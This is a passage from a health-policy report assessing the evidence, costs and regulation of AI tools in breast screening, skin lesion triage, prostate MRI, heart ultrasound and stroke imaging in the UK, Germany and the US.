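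The proportional gain in this calculation is optimistic because it counts none of the additional cancers as overdiagnosed. A smaller effect would require an even larger trial. Nobody is likely to run a trial of this size, so any estimate of lives saved will come from linked evidence, which combines trial results on detection and interval cancers with older data on survival by stage.

### What decides value for money

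The January 2026 analysis did not cover costs, but the trial's counts allow a rough estimate of what the saved reading time is worth. AI saved about 920 readings per 1,000 women, or about 18 hours at the 50 readings an hour that the MASAI team assumed in its interim report. At £120 an hour, that time is worth about £2,200, or about £2.20 per woman, if the radiologists put it to use. If health outcomes were the same in both groups, the software would have to cost less than about £2.20 per woman to be worth buying.

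The health effects could matter far more than the reading time. The next table uses assumed values to illustrate the effects of screening 1,000 women with AI instead of by double reading. The software costs £3 a woman. Extra recalls cost £300. AI prevents 0.06 deaths, each worth 7 QALYs after discounting, or 0.42 QALY in total. It also leads to 1.2 more cancer diagnoses, the MASAI figure after subtracting the fall in interval cancers. Each overdiagnosed woman costs £10,000 to treat and loses 0.5 QALY.

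| Share of the additional cancers that are overdiagnosed | Extra cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY | Highest price per woman worth paying at £20,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £1,100 | 0.42 | £2,600 | £10.30 |
| A quarter | £4,100 | 0.27 | £15,000 | £4.30 |
| Half | £7,100 | 0.12 | £59,000 | None |

If a quarter of the additional cancers are overdiagnosed and the radiologists' freed hours go unused, the cost per QALY rises from £15,000 to about £23,000. This turns the software from good value into poor value, even though its price, its accuracy in MASAI and the time it saves have not changed. A full model would also count the savings from treating fewer advanced cancers and the cost of bringing forward treatment that women would have needed anyway. But any model's estimate is only as reliable as its assumption about overdiagnosis, and a company's model that counts every extra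 cancer as a benefit of early detection will make almost any price look reasonable.

A programme could also raise the threshold for recall, giving up some of the gain in detection. Radiologists using AI might then find about as many cancers as two readers do now, with fewer false alarms and the same saving in time. The economic case would rest mainly on staff time and avoided recalls, which are easier to measure than overdiagnosis.

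### Why a Swedish trial does not settle a British decision

Sweden screens women every 18 to 24 months from age 40, while Britain screens them every three years. A quarter of the women in MASAI were under 47, too young for the British programme. The longer British gap gives a missed cancer more time to grow, so missing one does more harm and finding one early may do more good. It also leaves more cancers for readers to find at each visit, and it is hard to predict whether the extra cancers found with AI would be the same in number, the same as a percentage or neither.

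The benefit of AI also depends on existing practice. In South Korea one radiologist reads each mammogram, so AI cannot remove a second reading there. A Korean study found that adding AI raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 5.7 per 1,000 with no significant change in recalls. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found about 4% more cancers, which met its test for non-inferiority. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools these two studies with MASAI and reports a 13% increase in detection, with a confidence interval from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. The reviewers advise against using the pooled figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

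Recall rates also differ between settings. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists recalled about 38 women per 1,000 with or without AI, nearly twice MASAI's rate. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The study was not randomised, so its comparison is weaker than MASAI's, but its size and everyday setting make it useful evidence that the gain in detection is not limited to one Swedish region.

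MASAI used Transpara 1.7. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, researchers in Norway ran that version and the newer 2.1 on the same stored mammograms. The share of screen-detected cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% with the old version to 93.5% with the new one, so more of those cancers would go to two readers under MASAI's rules. The share of interval cancers given the top score was about the same, at 45.0% with the old version and 44.5% with the new one. The update was better at recognising cancers that radiologists already find but no better at recognising the ones they miss, which it would have to catch for interval cancers to fall. These results therefore don't support assuming that a newer version will improve on the MASAI result.

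### The UK National Screening Committee

The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers in all four UK countries on whether to change screening programmes. In its *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021), the committee did not recommend AI for breast screening. Its reviewers thought the software could make the programme better or worse. They had no good British studies, little information on how the software performed in different ethnic groups, and no prospective study comparing a whole screening pathway that used AI with current practice.

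The committee also explained why studies of stored mammograms could not provide the missing evidence. When software flags an old image that both readers cleared, there is no biopsy result to check it against. Researchers can check whether the woman later developed symptoms, but they cannot tell whether the image showed an early cancer, a harmless one or none. In a prospective study, doctors can recall the woman and find out. Some of those consulted proposed introducing AI gradually, first to sort images and later as a second reader. The committee replied that each use raises different problems and needs its own study first.

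MASAI has since provided a prospective comparison, though in Sweden. The committee had already invited researchers to lead a British study in May 2023 (UK National Screening Committee (2023)). It still does not recommend AI in the NHS programme, according to Clarisse de Vries, a researcher on a British study that compared 17 ways of using the software. In that study, covered in Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, the best results came from using AI both to replace the second reader and as an extra check.

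### EDITH

The British study is EDITH, a trial that began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026. It will include about 660,000 women at some 30 centres. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) sets out the plan. The researchers will randomly assign each clinic day at each centre to one of three groups:

- Two specialists read each mammogram, as now.
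- One specialist reads the mammogram, then AI takes the place of the second reader and looks for anything missed.
- AI reads first. One specialist reads the images it rates as low-risk and two read the rest, and those with a very high score always go to arbitration.

The third group's method is close to MASAI's. At least one person reads every image in all three groups. Women can opt out. If the software cannot read a woman's images, for example because she has breast implants, two people read them, but she stays in her assigned group for the analysis. The results will therefore reflect what a real programme would achieve.

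Four companies are taking part, and each centre will use one AI tool, assigned at random. The main result will therefore be an average over several products. Near the end of the trial, the researchers will compare the tools on its stored mammograms to see which works best with each make of X-ray machine.

The first main outcome is the number of cancers found. The researchers regard one more per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, a figure they took from MASAI. The second is the number of recalls, and AI will count as non-inferior if it adds no more than two per 1,000 women. In a programme of two million women a year, these figures would mean 2,000 more cancers diagnosed and 4,000 more women recalled. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who leads the trial with Fiona Gilbert, has said the team wants to avoid both needless recalls and overdiagnosis (The New Statesman).

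The detection rate cannot show whether the team has avoided overdiagnosis. EDITH will also count interval cancers and the cancers found at each woman's next screen, but only in a final analysis after at least three years of follow-up. Recruitment is due to end in November 2028, so that analysis cannot come before the end of 2031. The first analysis will come about two years earlier, and ministers may want to act on it. If it shows more cancers, few extra recalls and much less reading work, the committee will have to decide whether MASAI's interval cancer result is enough to justify going ahead. It would then be reasonable to approve AI to replace a reader on the basis of both trials, but any claim that it saves lives should wait for the later data.

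Those data should be much more precise than MASAI's because each group will have about 220,000 women. At the Swedish rate, each group would have about 390 interval cancers, compared with fewer than 100 in MASAI. The three-year gap between British screens should produce more. The uncertainty around the ratio would shrink to about 14% either way, before allowing for the grouping of women by clinic day.

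The researchers will also measure what AI reading costs the NHS and estimate cost-effectiveness for each tool and for different groups of women. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists (*'Real potential but not a quick fix'*).

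## Skin, prostate and heart ultrasound tools: use before the evidence is complete

The results of EDITH, on breast screening, are not yet available, but the NHS can already use some other AI tools whose evidence is incomplete. In 2025 and 2026 NICE considered three kinds for conditional use. It allowed a tool for skin lesions for three years, proposed allowing five for prostate scans for two years, and restricted four for heart ultrasound to research.

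### Skin lesions: software that can clear a patient on its own

British GPs urgently refer about 720,000 people a year to dermatologists for suspected skin cancer, and only about 6% have it. Many areas use teledermatology, in which a dermatologist first looks at photographs and then sees only some of the patients in person. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, analyses the photographs. If it labels a lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on when to seek help again. If it labels the lesion as cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case.

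NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025; updated March 2026, now HTG746) allows hospitals to use DERM in two ways. A clinician can check the lesions that DERM labels benign, which is called a second read, or DERM can work alone, so that no dermatologist looks at the lesions it clears. Under the guidance, the evidence NICE asked for must be being generated, hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy, and a clinician must review every lesion in people with black or brown skin.

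Company records from NHS services show that DERM working alone caught 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas. The records cover 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 of them had a final diagnosis and were assessed by a recent version of the software. In a study that compared DERM with teledermatology, the software caught 94% of cancers and the dermatologists 97%. The wide confidence intervals imply that the study included fewer than 100 cancers, so the difference was probably two patients. In another study, DERM caught 96% of cancers and dermatologists seeing patients in person caught 94%, but DERM cleared only 45% of harmless lesions, while the dermatologists cleared 77%.

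NICE's external assessors estimated that a second read would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. It would also use up much of the dermatologists' time that the software is meant to save. At two NHS trusts, the second reader overturned 40% to 50% of the cases that DERM had marked for discharge. The table applies these figures to 1,000 eligible lesions, 60 of them cancers, and assumes that DERM clears 42% of harmless lesions, as the company's economic model does:

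| | DERM alone | DERM with a second read |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 3 | about 1 |
| Harmless lesions discharged | about 395 | about 200 to 240 |

Skin Analytics charges £17 for a second read by its own dermatologist. Checking only the 400 or so lesions labelled benign would cost about £6,800, or £3,800 for each additional cancer found. That seems a low price for finding a melanoma. The larger burden would be the 160 to 200 extra patients who go back to an NHS dermatologist.

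The assessors calculated that DERM working alone could roughly halve referrals of eligible lesions to a dermatologist within the urgent pathway. About a quarter of lesions are ineligible, for example because hair covers them or they are on the palms, soles or nails, so the fall across all urgent referrals would be nearer 38%. Teledermatology alone can also keep many patients out of clinics. Estimates of the share of harmless lesions it clears range from 35% to 84%, and whether DERM is good value depends heavily on the true figure.

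DERM is unlikely to pay for itself against a good teledermatology service unless it also prevents in-person appointments. At the basic price of £30 per referral, a hospital pays £30,000 to assess 1,000 lesions and clear about 400 of them, or £75 for each lesion that a dermatologist does not have to look at. At £120 an hour, £75 would pay for 37 minutes of a specialist's time, which is longer than anyone needs to review a few photographs. However, dermatologists' time is arguably worth more than it costs where hospitals cannot hire more of them. A 2021 national report counted 659 consultants in post in England and 159 full-time vacancies.

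The evidence is thinnest for people with black or brown skin. Skin Analytics' data show no missed cancers in this group, but only 3% of the lesions with confirmed diagnoses came from people with the two darkest skin types, and few of those can have been cancers. If there were 30 cancers and DERM caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. The company argues that existing care also serves these patients badly, because GPs more often put them on routine waiting lists, where they may wait up to 12 months. Those delays are a good reason to want a better test, but DERM cannot assess palms and soles, where people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have lesions.

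### How a challenge reversed the verdict

NICE's committee had originally wanted DERM, the skin tool, used only in research. Its first draft cited the risk of missed or delayed diagnoses, and the committee pointed out that DERM working alone might wrongly discharge one in 20 people with melanoma. Critics replied in consultation comments that the committee had left out the harm of doing nothing. They cited a backlog of 441,000 routine appointments and the one in three melanomas and squamous cell cancers that were on non-urgent lists.

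Some stakeholders then challenged the decision under NICE's procedure for breaches of process. NICE sent the challenge to a panel, which found that the committee had not followed the framework for early assessments. The framework required the committee to weigh patients' views, the likely size of the benefits and risks, and whether safeguards could make the tool safe to use in the meantime. The panel held that the committee's own findings met these tests, so NICE changed the verdict to conditional use. The evidence had barely changed, and the new verdict came from comparing the risk of using the tool with the risk of leaving patients in the existing queue.

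### The evidence generation plan, item by item

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) sets out the evidence Skin Analytics must supply. It lists two essential gaps, which the company must fill before the committee can recommend routine use.

The first essential gap covers care pathway outcomes: referrals, face-to-face appointments, biopsies, time to diagnosis or discharge, costs, and the share of lesions the software can assess. The second is accuracy in people with black or brown skin. Accuracy compared with teledermatology was also essential until March 2026, when NICE moved it to the list of evidence that would only support a decision. This may be because NICE now rates the existing evidence on this point as good, though indirect, but the change is still odd because missed cancers were the committee's main worry. The data would not be hard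 to get. Reliably distinguishing a sensitivity of 94% from one of 97% takes about 750 cancers in each group, or some 25,000 urgent referrals in total, which is less than two weeks' worth for the whole country.

The comparator is teledermatology without AI, in services with similar patients. A comparison with hospitals that still send everyone to a face-to-face appointment would make DERM look better.

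NICE proposes two non-randomised study designs. One compares services that use DERM with services that do not, adjusting for differences between their patients. The other compares the same service before and after it introduces the software, leaving a gap for staff to learn to use it. The before-and-after design is easier, but urgent referrals have been growing by about 11% a year, which could hide a real saving. Either study should cover DERM working alone and DERM with a second read. Researchers can count missed cancers only by tracing the patients the software discharged. They could do this through the national cancer registry, which NICE lists as a data source, although some missed cancers will surface only after the study ends.

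The NHS pays for the software, and Skin Analytics must fund the studies. The company takes £2.30 off its combined price of £38.20 per referral if the hospital shares its biopsy results. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, the company alone must generate evidence, and hospitals do not have to take part. The data may therefore come mainly from willing, well-organised hospitals, where the tool is likely to perform best.

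The evidence period is the usual three years, to May 2028, with regular checks by NICE. The company then submits its results and NICE decides on routine use. A company that is running late can ask for an extension. NICE may withdraw the guidance if the data are late, but the plan does not end use automatically on the final day.

### Prostate MRI: a second pair of eyes

Men with suspected prostate cancer usually have an MRI scan before a biopsy, and the accuracy of the reading depends on the radiologist's experience. The draft guidance of 23 October 2026 covers software that marks suspicious areas on these scans. It would allow the use of five products for two years with NHS funding: AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, DeepHealth Prostate, ProstatID, Prostate Intelligence and QP-Prostate. Two others, hProstate and mdProstate, need more research first. The guidance was still a draft in early December.

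NICE's chief medical officer told Healthcare Today that radiologists will still review every scan as well as the software's marks (*NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer*, 2026). An error by the software is therefore less dangerous than one by DERM working alone. The committee expected the most benefit in hospitals without specialist readers.

According to pharmaphorum, the five companies must show how accurate their products are in ordinary practice and how the products affect the number of biopsies, waits for biopsy and diagnosis, radiologists' workload and patient outcomes. Two years is long enough to measure changes in biopsies and waiting times, but too short to find out whether fewer men die, because most prostate cancers grow slowly.

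Accuracy studies only partly show whether these tools benefit patients. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* reports that Prostate Intelligence was no worse than radiologists at detecting cancer, patient by patient, in 252 men scanned at six sites. About 31% had clinically significant cancer. The researchers assumed that men with a clear MRI and no biopsy were free of it, so the study would have missed any cancer in these men that did not show up on the scan. As in breast screening, finding more cancers does not always help patients, because many prostate tumours never cause symptoms and a tool that marks more of them could send more men for unnecessary biopsies. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, Prabhakar Rajan, a professor of urology, distinguished "promising performance" at spotting abnormalities from evidence that patients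 do better.

### Heart ultrasound: minutes saved, but for whom?

Doctors use an ultrasound scan of the heart, or echocardiogram, to diagnose heart failure. In June 2025, 156,059 people in England were waiting for one. Software can take the measurements from the images and draft the report, which staff otherwise do by hand. In May 2026 NICE asked for more research on four such products (EchoConfidence, EchoGo Heart Failure, Ligence Heart and Us2.ai) before the NHS could fund them (guidance HTG779).

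In a British study, EchoConfidence took 3.2 seconds to do an analysis that took two human readers more than nine minutes each, and a Japanese study of Us2.ai found a similar saving. NICE accepted that the software was generally accurate. But the studies did not make clear which parts of the appointment had become shorter, many of them left out difficult cases and poor images, and none showed that hospitals saw more patients. Clinical experts warned that staff might need longer than before if they had to check and correct the software's results, and longer appointments would delay diagnosis.

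The results of the assessors' economic model depend heavily on how much time the tools save. The model assumes that a 45-minute appointment falls to 36 minutes, so a clinic sees 12 patients a day instead of 10. On that assumption, EchoConfidence saves £3.14 a patient, while Us2.ai adds 92p a patient, or £1,674 per QALY gained. Both gain 0.0005 QALY a patient, about four hours of full health. But if staff spent five of the nine saved minutes checking the results, the appointment would last 41 minutes and a 450-minute working day would still fit only ten patients.

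Several studies are under way, including two randomised trials of Us2.ai, but those trials test it as part of a screening strategy. The committee concluded that the studies would not fill all the gaps in the evidence.

### What separated yes from no

It is natural to assume that the riskiest tool would get the strictest verdict. The opposite happened:

| | Skin lesions | Prostate MRI | Heart ultrasound |
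|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Conditional use | Conditional use (draft) | Research only |
| Possible harm | Discharging a patient who has cancer | Unneeded biopsies, or false reassurance | Wrong measurements, or longer waits |
| Human check | None on cleared lesions, except in black or brown skin | Radiologist reviews every scan | Staff review the results, and a specialist makes the diagnosis |
| Pressure on the service | 441,000 waiting for routine appointments | Too few radiologists | 156,059 waiting for a scan |
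| Evidence of the main benefit | Fewer referrals, from three NHS sites | Possible gain in accuracy | Faster analysis, with no evidence of shorter waits |

All three services are short of staff, so unmet need does not explain the difference. The difficulty of reversing a decision to adopt the tools does not explain it either. Hospitals pay per use for both DERM and the heart tools and could stop without writing off much equipment, although a dermatology department that had cut its clinics would find it harder to go back. NICE also gives reversal little weight in its published reasoning on the three topics.

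The likelihood of getting more data is also a weak explanation for why NICE conditionally recommended the skin tool but not the heart tools. When NICE published the skin guidance, its assessors had found no ongoing studies, whereas the heart tools had several. The skin tool, DERM, had the advantage that NHS hospitals had been using it since 2020, so NICE could see an effect on referrals there. For the heart tools, the committee had to infer the whole benefit from a time saving measured elsewhere. That is a reasonable distinction, but the skin tool got its conditional recommendation only because of a successful challenge, and a similar challenge might have helped the heart tools. They were good value in every scenario modelled, and a cheap trial period in a few dozen clinics would have answered the main question of how many patients clinics see in a day.

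### What knowing more is worth

Health economists use value of information to decide when to wait for evidence. It is the average gain from making a decision with better knowledge rather than making it now.

A hypothetical tool has a 60% chance of gaining £100 per patient, in net monetary benefit, and a 40% chance of losing £200. Its expected value is 0.6 × £100 − 0.4 × £200, or −£20, so a payer that has to decide today rejects it and gains nothing. If the payer could first learn whether the tool was beneficial, it would adopt the tool only in that case, for an expected gain of 0.6 × £100, or £60. Perfect information is therefore worth £60 per patient, or £3 million for 50,000 patients, and no study of the tool can be worth more.

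Real studies can be wrong. Suppose that a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, and that the payer adopts the tool if the result is favourable. The payer gains £100 in 48% of cases and loses £200 in 8%, an average gain of £32 per patient. For 50,000 patients, the study is worth £1.6 million, so a £2 million trial would cost more than it is worth.

A committee can use the same arithmetic to choose between conditional use and research only. Suppose it takes 10,000 of the 50,000 patients to find out whether the tool is worth buying. If the NHS pays for the tool in the meantime, it can expect to lose £20 per patient, or £200,000. Knowing the answer is worth £60 for each of the other 40,000 patients, or £2.4 million. Research-only status avoids the £200,000 loss, but the study may never happen if the company has no sales to pay for it. Conditional use is the better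 choice if it raises the chance of getting the data by more than about eight percentage points, since £200,000 is about 8% of £2.4 million. This holds only if NICE withdraws the tool when the data are bad or missing. If the NHS keeps buying it for all 50,000 patients, it can expect to lose £1 million.

Collecting more data can also be worthwhile after the committee approves a tool. If the chance of success in the example were 70%, the expected result would be +£10 per patient and the payer would adopt the tool. Knowing whether the tool would succeed would still be worth £60 per patient, because the payer would avoid a 30% chance of losing £200.

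### No verdict yet on the data

NICE does not appear to have confirmed or withdrawn its conditional recommendation for any AI tool based on the data it asked for. The scheme is new, and its evidence periods are long. Among other conditionally recommended tools, four that look for fractures on X-rays have two years to gather evidence, according to Healthcare Management's *NICE publishes guidance on use of AI*. Five that look for growths during bowel examinations have four years, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE backs five AI tools for bowel cancer screening*. NICE published the fracture guidance in early 2025, so its review should be one of the first tests of the scheme.

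The changes so far have had other causes. NICE now recommends CaRi-Heart for routine use, but it had previously recommended it only for research. NICE removed one chest X-ray product, Red dot, from its list because the company no longer sells it in the UK. Until NICE withdraws its recommendation for a product that hospitals like, companies cannot know how seriously to take the deadline.

### Germany's deadline

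Germany has had a stricter timetable since 2020. Its scheme covers apps that patients use themselves, such as programs for insomnia, anxiety or back pain, but not software that reads scans for doctors. The apps are known as DiGA, from the German for "digital health applications". Doctors can prescribe any app in an official directory, and the statutory health insurers, which cover about nine in ten Germans, must pay for it.

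The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices decides on an application within three months. An app with a comparative study showing a benefit gets a permanent place. The benefit can be better health or an improvement in care that matters to patients, such as help managing an illness. An app with promising early data and a credible study plan gets a provisional place for 12 months, which the institute can extend by up to another 12. If the study does not show a benefit by then, the app loses its place.

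By the end of 2024 the institute had admitted 68 apps, according to the insurers' national association. Only about a fifth had proved a benefit when admitted. Around ten of the 68 had since left the directory, and more than half of the rest had a permanent place. So the deadline does remove products, which NICE's scheme has not yet done. It also leads to trials, but patients in them usually know which treatment they are getting and often rate their own symptoms, which tends to make an app look more effective than it is.

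The insurers object mainly to the price. A company sets its own price for the first year, even for an app that is only provisionally listed in the directory, and a price negotiated with the insurers applies after that. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration board decides. The price of the insomnia app somnio fell from €464 to about €225 for 90 days, and negotiated prices have generally been about half the original or less. If 5,000 patients had used somnio in its first year, the insurers would have paid about €1.2 million more than at the later price. They do not get the first year's money back when an app fails. By the end of 2024 they had spent about €234 million on the scheme. They want the directory to admit only apps with a proven benefit, at a negotiated price from the first day.

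App companies reply that they have to pay for a trial before they have many users, and that few would run one without the early income. Under value-of-information analysis, paying for an unproven app can be worthwhile if it leads to a trial that would not otherwise happen, but the payer should pay less than for a proven app because the unproven one may not work. In Germany, insurers instead pay the most when the evidence is weakest. A 2024 law ties at least 20% of the negotiated price to measured results from 2026, but it does not change the first-year price.

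## Stroke imaging software: faster treatment and American payment rules

Like German insurers, Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, spent most on software when the evidence for it was weakest. In September 2020 it agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for using Viz LVO, a program that checks brain scans for blocked arteries. NICE guidance in early 2024 allowed the NHS to use this kind of software only while companies and hospitals gathered more evidence. By then a randomised trial had found that automated alerts saved about 11 minutes, but it is still uncertain whether patients end up less disabled.

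### What the software does, and why minutes matter

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery and cuts off blood to part of the brain. If the clot is in a large artery, a specialist can often remove it through a thin tube, usually passed up from the groin, in a procedure called thrombectomy. Some patients also get a clot-dissolving drug (thrombolysis). A CT angiogram shows the blockage, but someone has to look at the scan, recognise the blockage and call in the thrombectomy team.

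The software analyses the scan within about five minutes. If it detects a blocked large artery, it alerts the stroke team on their phones, where they can view the images and message each other. The best-known products are Viz, RapidAI and Brainomix's e-Stroke, also sold as Brainomix 360 Stroke.

Researchers measure disability after a stroke on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Patients who score 0 to 2 can live independently. In 2016 Jeffrey Saver and colleagues pooled five randomised trials of clot removal to see how delay affected the score. For every 1,000 patients whose artery was reopened, reopening it 15 minutes sooner after they arrived at hospital was associated with 39 patients being less disabled three months later, 25 of whom became independent. Delay made no clear difference to deaths. The trials had strict entry criteria, so the effect may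 be smaller in ordinary practice.

### The Houston trial

The best-designed test of the alerts is *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which studied four Houston-area hospitals from January 2021 to February 2022. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which all the hospitals start without the technology and adopt it one at a time. The order was random, except that the main teaching hospital went last because its many trainees needed more preparation. The hospitals still waiting for the software served as a comparison, so a general improvement in stroke care would not be mistaken for an effect of the alerts.

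The trial included 243 patients who had clot removal. The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 100 minutes before the alerts were introduced and 88 minutes after. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, the researchers estimated a reduction of 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Part of this reduction may come from the messaging app, or from staff knowing that colleagues could see how quickly they responded.

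At 90 days, 42% of the patients treated with the alerts in place were independent, compared with 32% of the others, but the adjusted odds ratio was 1.3 with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0. The trial was far too small to measure an effect on independence. By Saver's figures, treating patients 11 minutes sooner should make about 18 more in every 1,000 independent, and a trial would need roughly 22,000 clot removals to detect that reliably. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, much more than treatment 11 minutes sooner could explain. The researchers had no clear explanation, though fewer of the later patients had a blocked internal carotid artery, which carries a higher risk of death.

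The trial also excluded patients transferred from other hospitals. It counted only those who had clot removal, so it could not show whether the alerts led doctors to treat more people.

### England: a before-and-after comparison with controls

In England, nearly three quarters of stroke patients first go to a hospital that can give clot-dissolving drugs but mostly cannot remove clots. Staff there must spot the blockage and arrange an ambulance to a larger centre. In *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (2025), Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues studied what happened when 26 hospitals, including 20 of this kind, began using the Brainomix software. They used a national audit that covers all 107 English hospitals admitting acute stroke patients.

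As with HeartFlow, other changes in care could explain part of any rise, so the researchers used the hospitals outside the programme as controls:

| Share of stroke patients who had clot removal | January 2019 to February 2020 | January 2022 to February 2023 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 hospitals in the programme | 2.3% | 4.6% | 2.3 points |
| 81 other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% | 1.0 point |

Subtracting the rise at the other hospitals from the rise at the programme's hospitals leaves 1.3 percentage points. If the rate at the programme's hospitals would otherwise have grown by about 60%, as it did at the others, it would have reached about 3.8%, which leaves 0.9 points. So between 140 and 210 of the 751 clot removals in the later period were beyond the trend. The researchers' test, which compares proportional growth, gives an odds ratio of 1.24 (1.08 to 1.43). Their article prints the number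 of untreated patients where the totals should be, so rates calculated from its counts are slightly higher than the correct ones in the table.

This method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the programme. But the 26 hospitals were not chosen at random, and at the start they already gave clot-dissolving drugs to 15% of patients, compared with 10% elsewhere. If the clot-removal centre in one of the four regional networks had extended its opening hours, rates would have risen there with or without software. Guidelines were also widening the group of eligible patients, and well-organised networks may have responded faster. However, by the end of the later period 56 of the 81 comparison hospitals had bought AI software themselves, up from five, which would hide some of its effect.

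The study also compared patients within the 26 hospitals, where doctors used the software for 54% of patients after its introduction. Of the patients it was used for, 5.9% had clot removal, compared with 3.4% of the rest. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.57, or 1.29 with a stricter method of matching similar patients. This comparison is much weaker evidence, because doctors have more reason to run the software when they suspect a large blockage. The figures for clot-dissolving drugs suggest that this bias is large. Patients assessed with the software were about twice as likely to get the drugs, yet the share of all patients getting them in those hospitals fell from 15.0% to 13.2%, much as it did elsewhere. If the software had doubled the chance of treatment, the overall rate should have risen.

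The same caution applies to the most striking result, that patients sent on for clot removal left the first hospital after a median of 128 minutes when doctors had used the software and 192 minutes when they had not. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) attributed treatment "more than an hour earlier" to the tool and stated that around 15,000 patients had directly benefited. That figure counts all the patients whose scans the software analysed, only 912 of whom had a clot removed. Nagaratnam and colleagues, four of whom work for Brainomix, write that their results cannot prove cause and effect. At discharge, 47.1% of patients assessed with the software were independent, against 45.6% of the others, and 10.5% of each group had died. Six-month disability scores were available for fewer than a quarter of patients.

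### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most newer studies compare one hospital or region before and after it adopted the software, without a control group. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (2026), which covers 970 patients, reports that the median time from scan to the start of clot removal at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Sweden fell from 47 to 35 minutes after the region introduced the Brainomix software. In the United States, *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reports faster treatment, in 222 patients at a single centre. One author works for Viz.ai.

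A New York study presented in December 2026 found no such gain. Maria Sanmartin and colleagues compared 205 patients treated at a large stroke centre in 2014–2018 with 671 treated in 2021–2024, after it had installed several AI tools. Neither the time from scan to treatment nor where patients went on discharge differed significantly between the groups (Mann, 2026, *AI Tools Show Limited Impact on Stroke Outcomes at Already-Optimized Centers*). Sanmartin attributes this to the centre's earlier heavy investment in speed, which left little to gain. That is plausible, though the gap of several years between the groups could also hide an effect.

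Hospitals that transfer patients have more room to improve. In a 2023 US study by Field and colleagues, described in the review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* (2026), transfers to the main centre became 37 minutes faster after the surrounding hospitals got Viz, and treatment on arrival there 15 minutes faster. *AI-based software to support mechanical thrombectomy transfer decision*, by Koszarska, Kotlińska and colleagues, examined five small Polish hospitals that could not send scans electronically. Patients spent a median of 104 minutes there before leaving, and nearly half of that was the wait between the CT angiogram and the decision to treat. Faster reading and sharing of scans could therefore save at most about 50 minutes in those hospitals, since software does not make the ambulance come sooner.

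### Medicare's add-on payment

Medicare pays a hospital a fixed sum for each admission, set by diagnosis. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calculates these sums from past claims, so they take a few years to reflect the cost of new software. In the meantime, the new technology add-on payment covers part of the extra cost. To qualify, a product must be new, cost enough to make the fixed sum inadequate, and offer a "substantial clinical improvement" over what exists. For 2021 CMS approved 16 of 22 applications, according to ASTRO, the American radiation oncologists' society.

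A company can meet the improvement test with evidence of better outcomes, such as fewer deaths or a shorter recovery, or by showing that its product diagnoses a condition earlier than existing methods and that this changes how doctors treat the patient. Stroke alerts fit the second description well, and older trials of clot removal link faster treatment to less disability. Viz.ai says it gave CMS evidence of both faster treatment and better outcomes (Endovascular Today's *Viz.ai's Stroke Platform Receives New Technology Add-On Payment From CMS* (2020)). The published studies of its product were small at that point. One Texas study of 43 transferred patients found that those treated after the product was introduced reached the main centre about 22 minutes sooner than those treated before.

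The payment is 65% of the technology's cost or 65% of the cost of the whole stay above the fixed sum, whichever is lower. The $1,040 maximum therefore implies a cost of $1,600 per patient, and a hospital received nothing if the patient's stay cost less than the fixed sum. Price affected only the size of the payment, because the test does not measure whether the improvement is worth the money, and US law forbids Medicare to use a cost-per-QALY threshold.

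The payment also applied only to inpatients. Small hospitals that scan patients in the emergency department and then transfer them do not normally admit them, so the hospitals with the most to gain from the software were the least likely to be paid for it.

Medicare's add-on payment, approved before the Houston trial began, also affected the research. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues give it as one reason for reluctance to withhold the software for long, which is partly why they ran a short trial with a staggered start.

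CMS extended the payment until the end of the 2022 fiscal year, and hospitals using a competing product could also claim it, according to RapidAI's *Understanding NTAP*. After September 2022, hospitals had to pay for the software from the usual fixed sum. CMS did not require evidence by then that patients had benefited. Hospitals nevertheless kept using the products, and a June 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies Across the Stroke Continuum*, describes them as embedded in many stroke centres.

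### How Medicare pays for AI in 2026

Makers of new software for inpatients can still apply for an add-on payment. Payment for outpatient care, which includes most scans, has been a patchwork, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026). Medicare pays separately for a few programs, including HeartFlow, and covers others in its payment for the scan.

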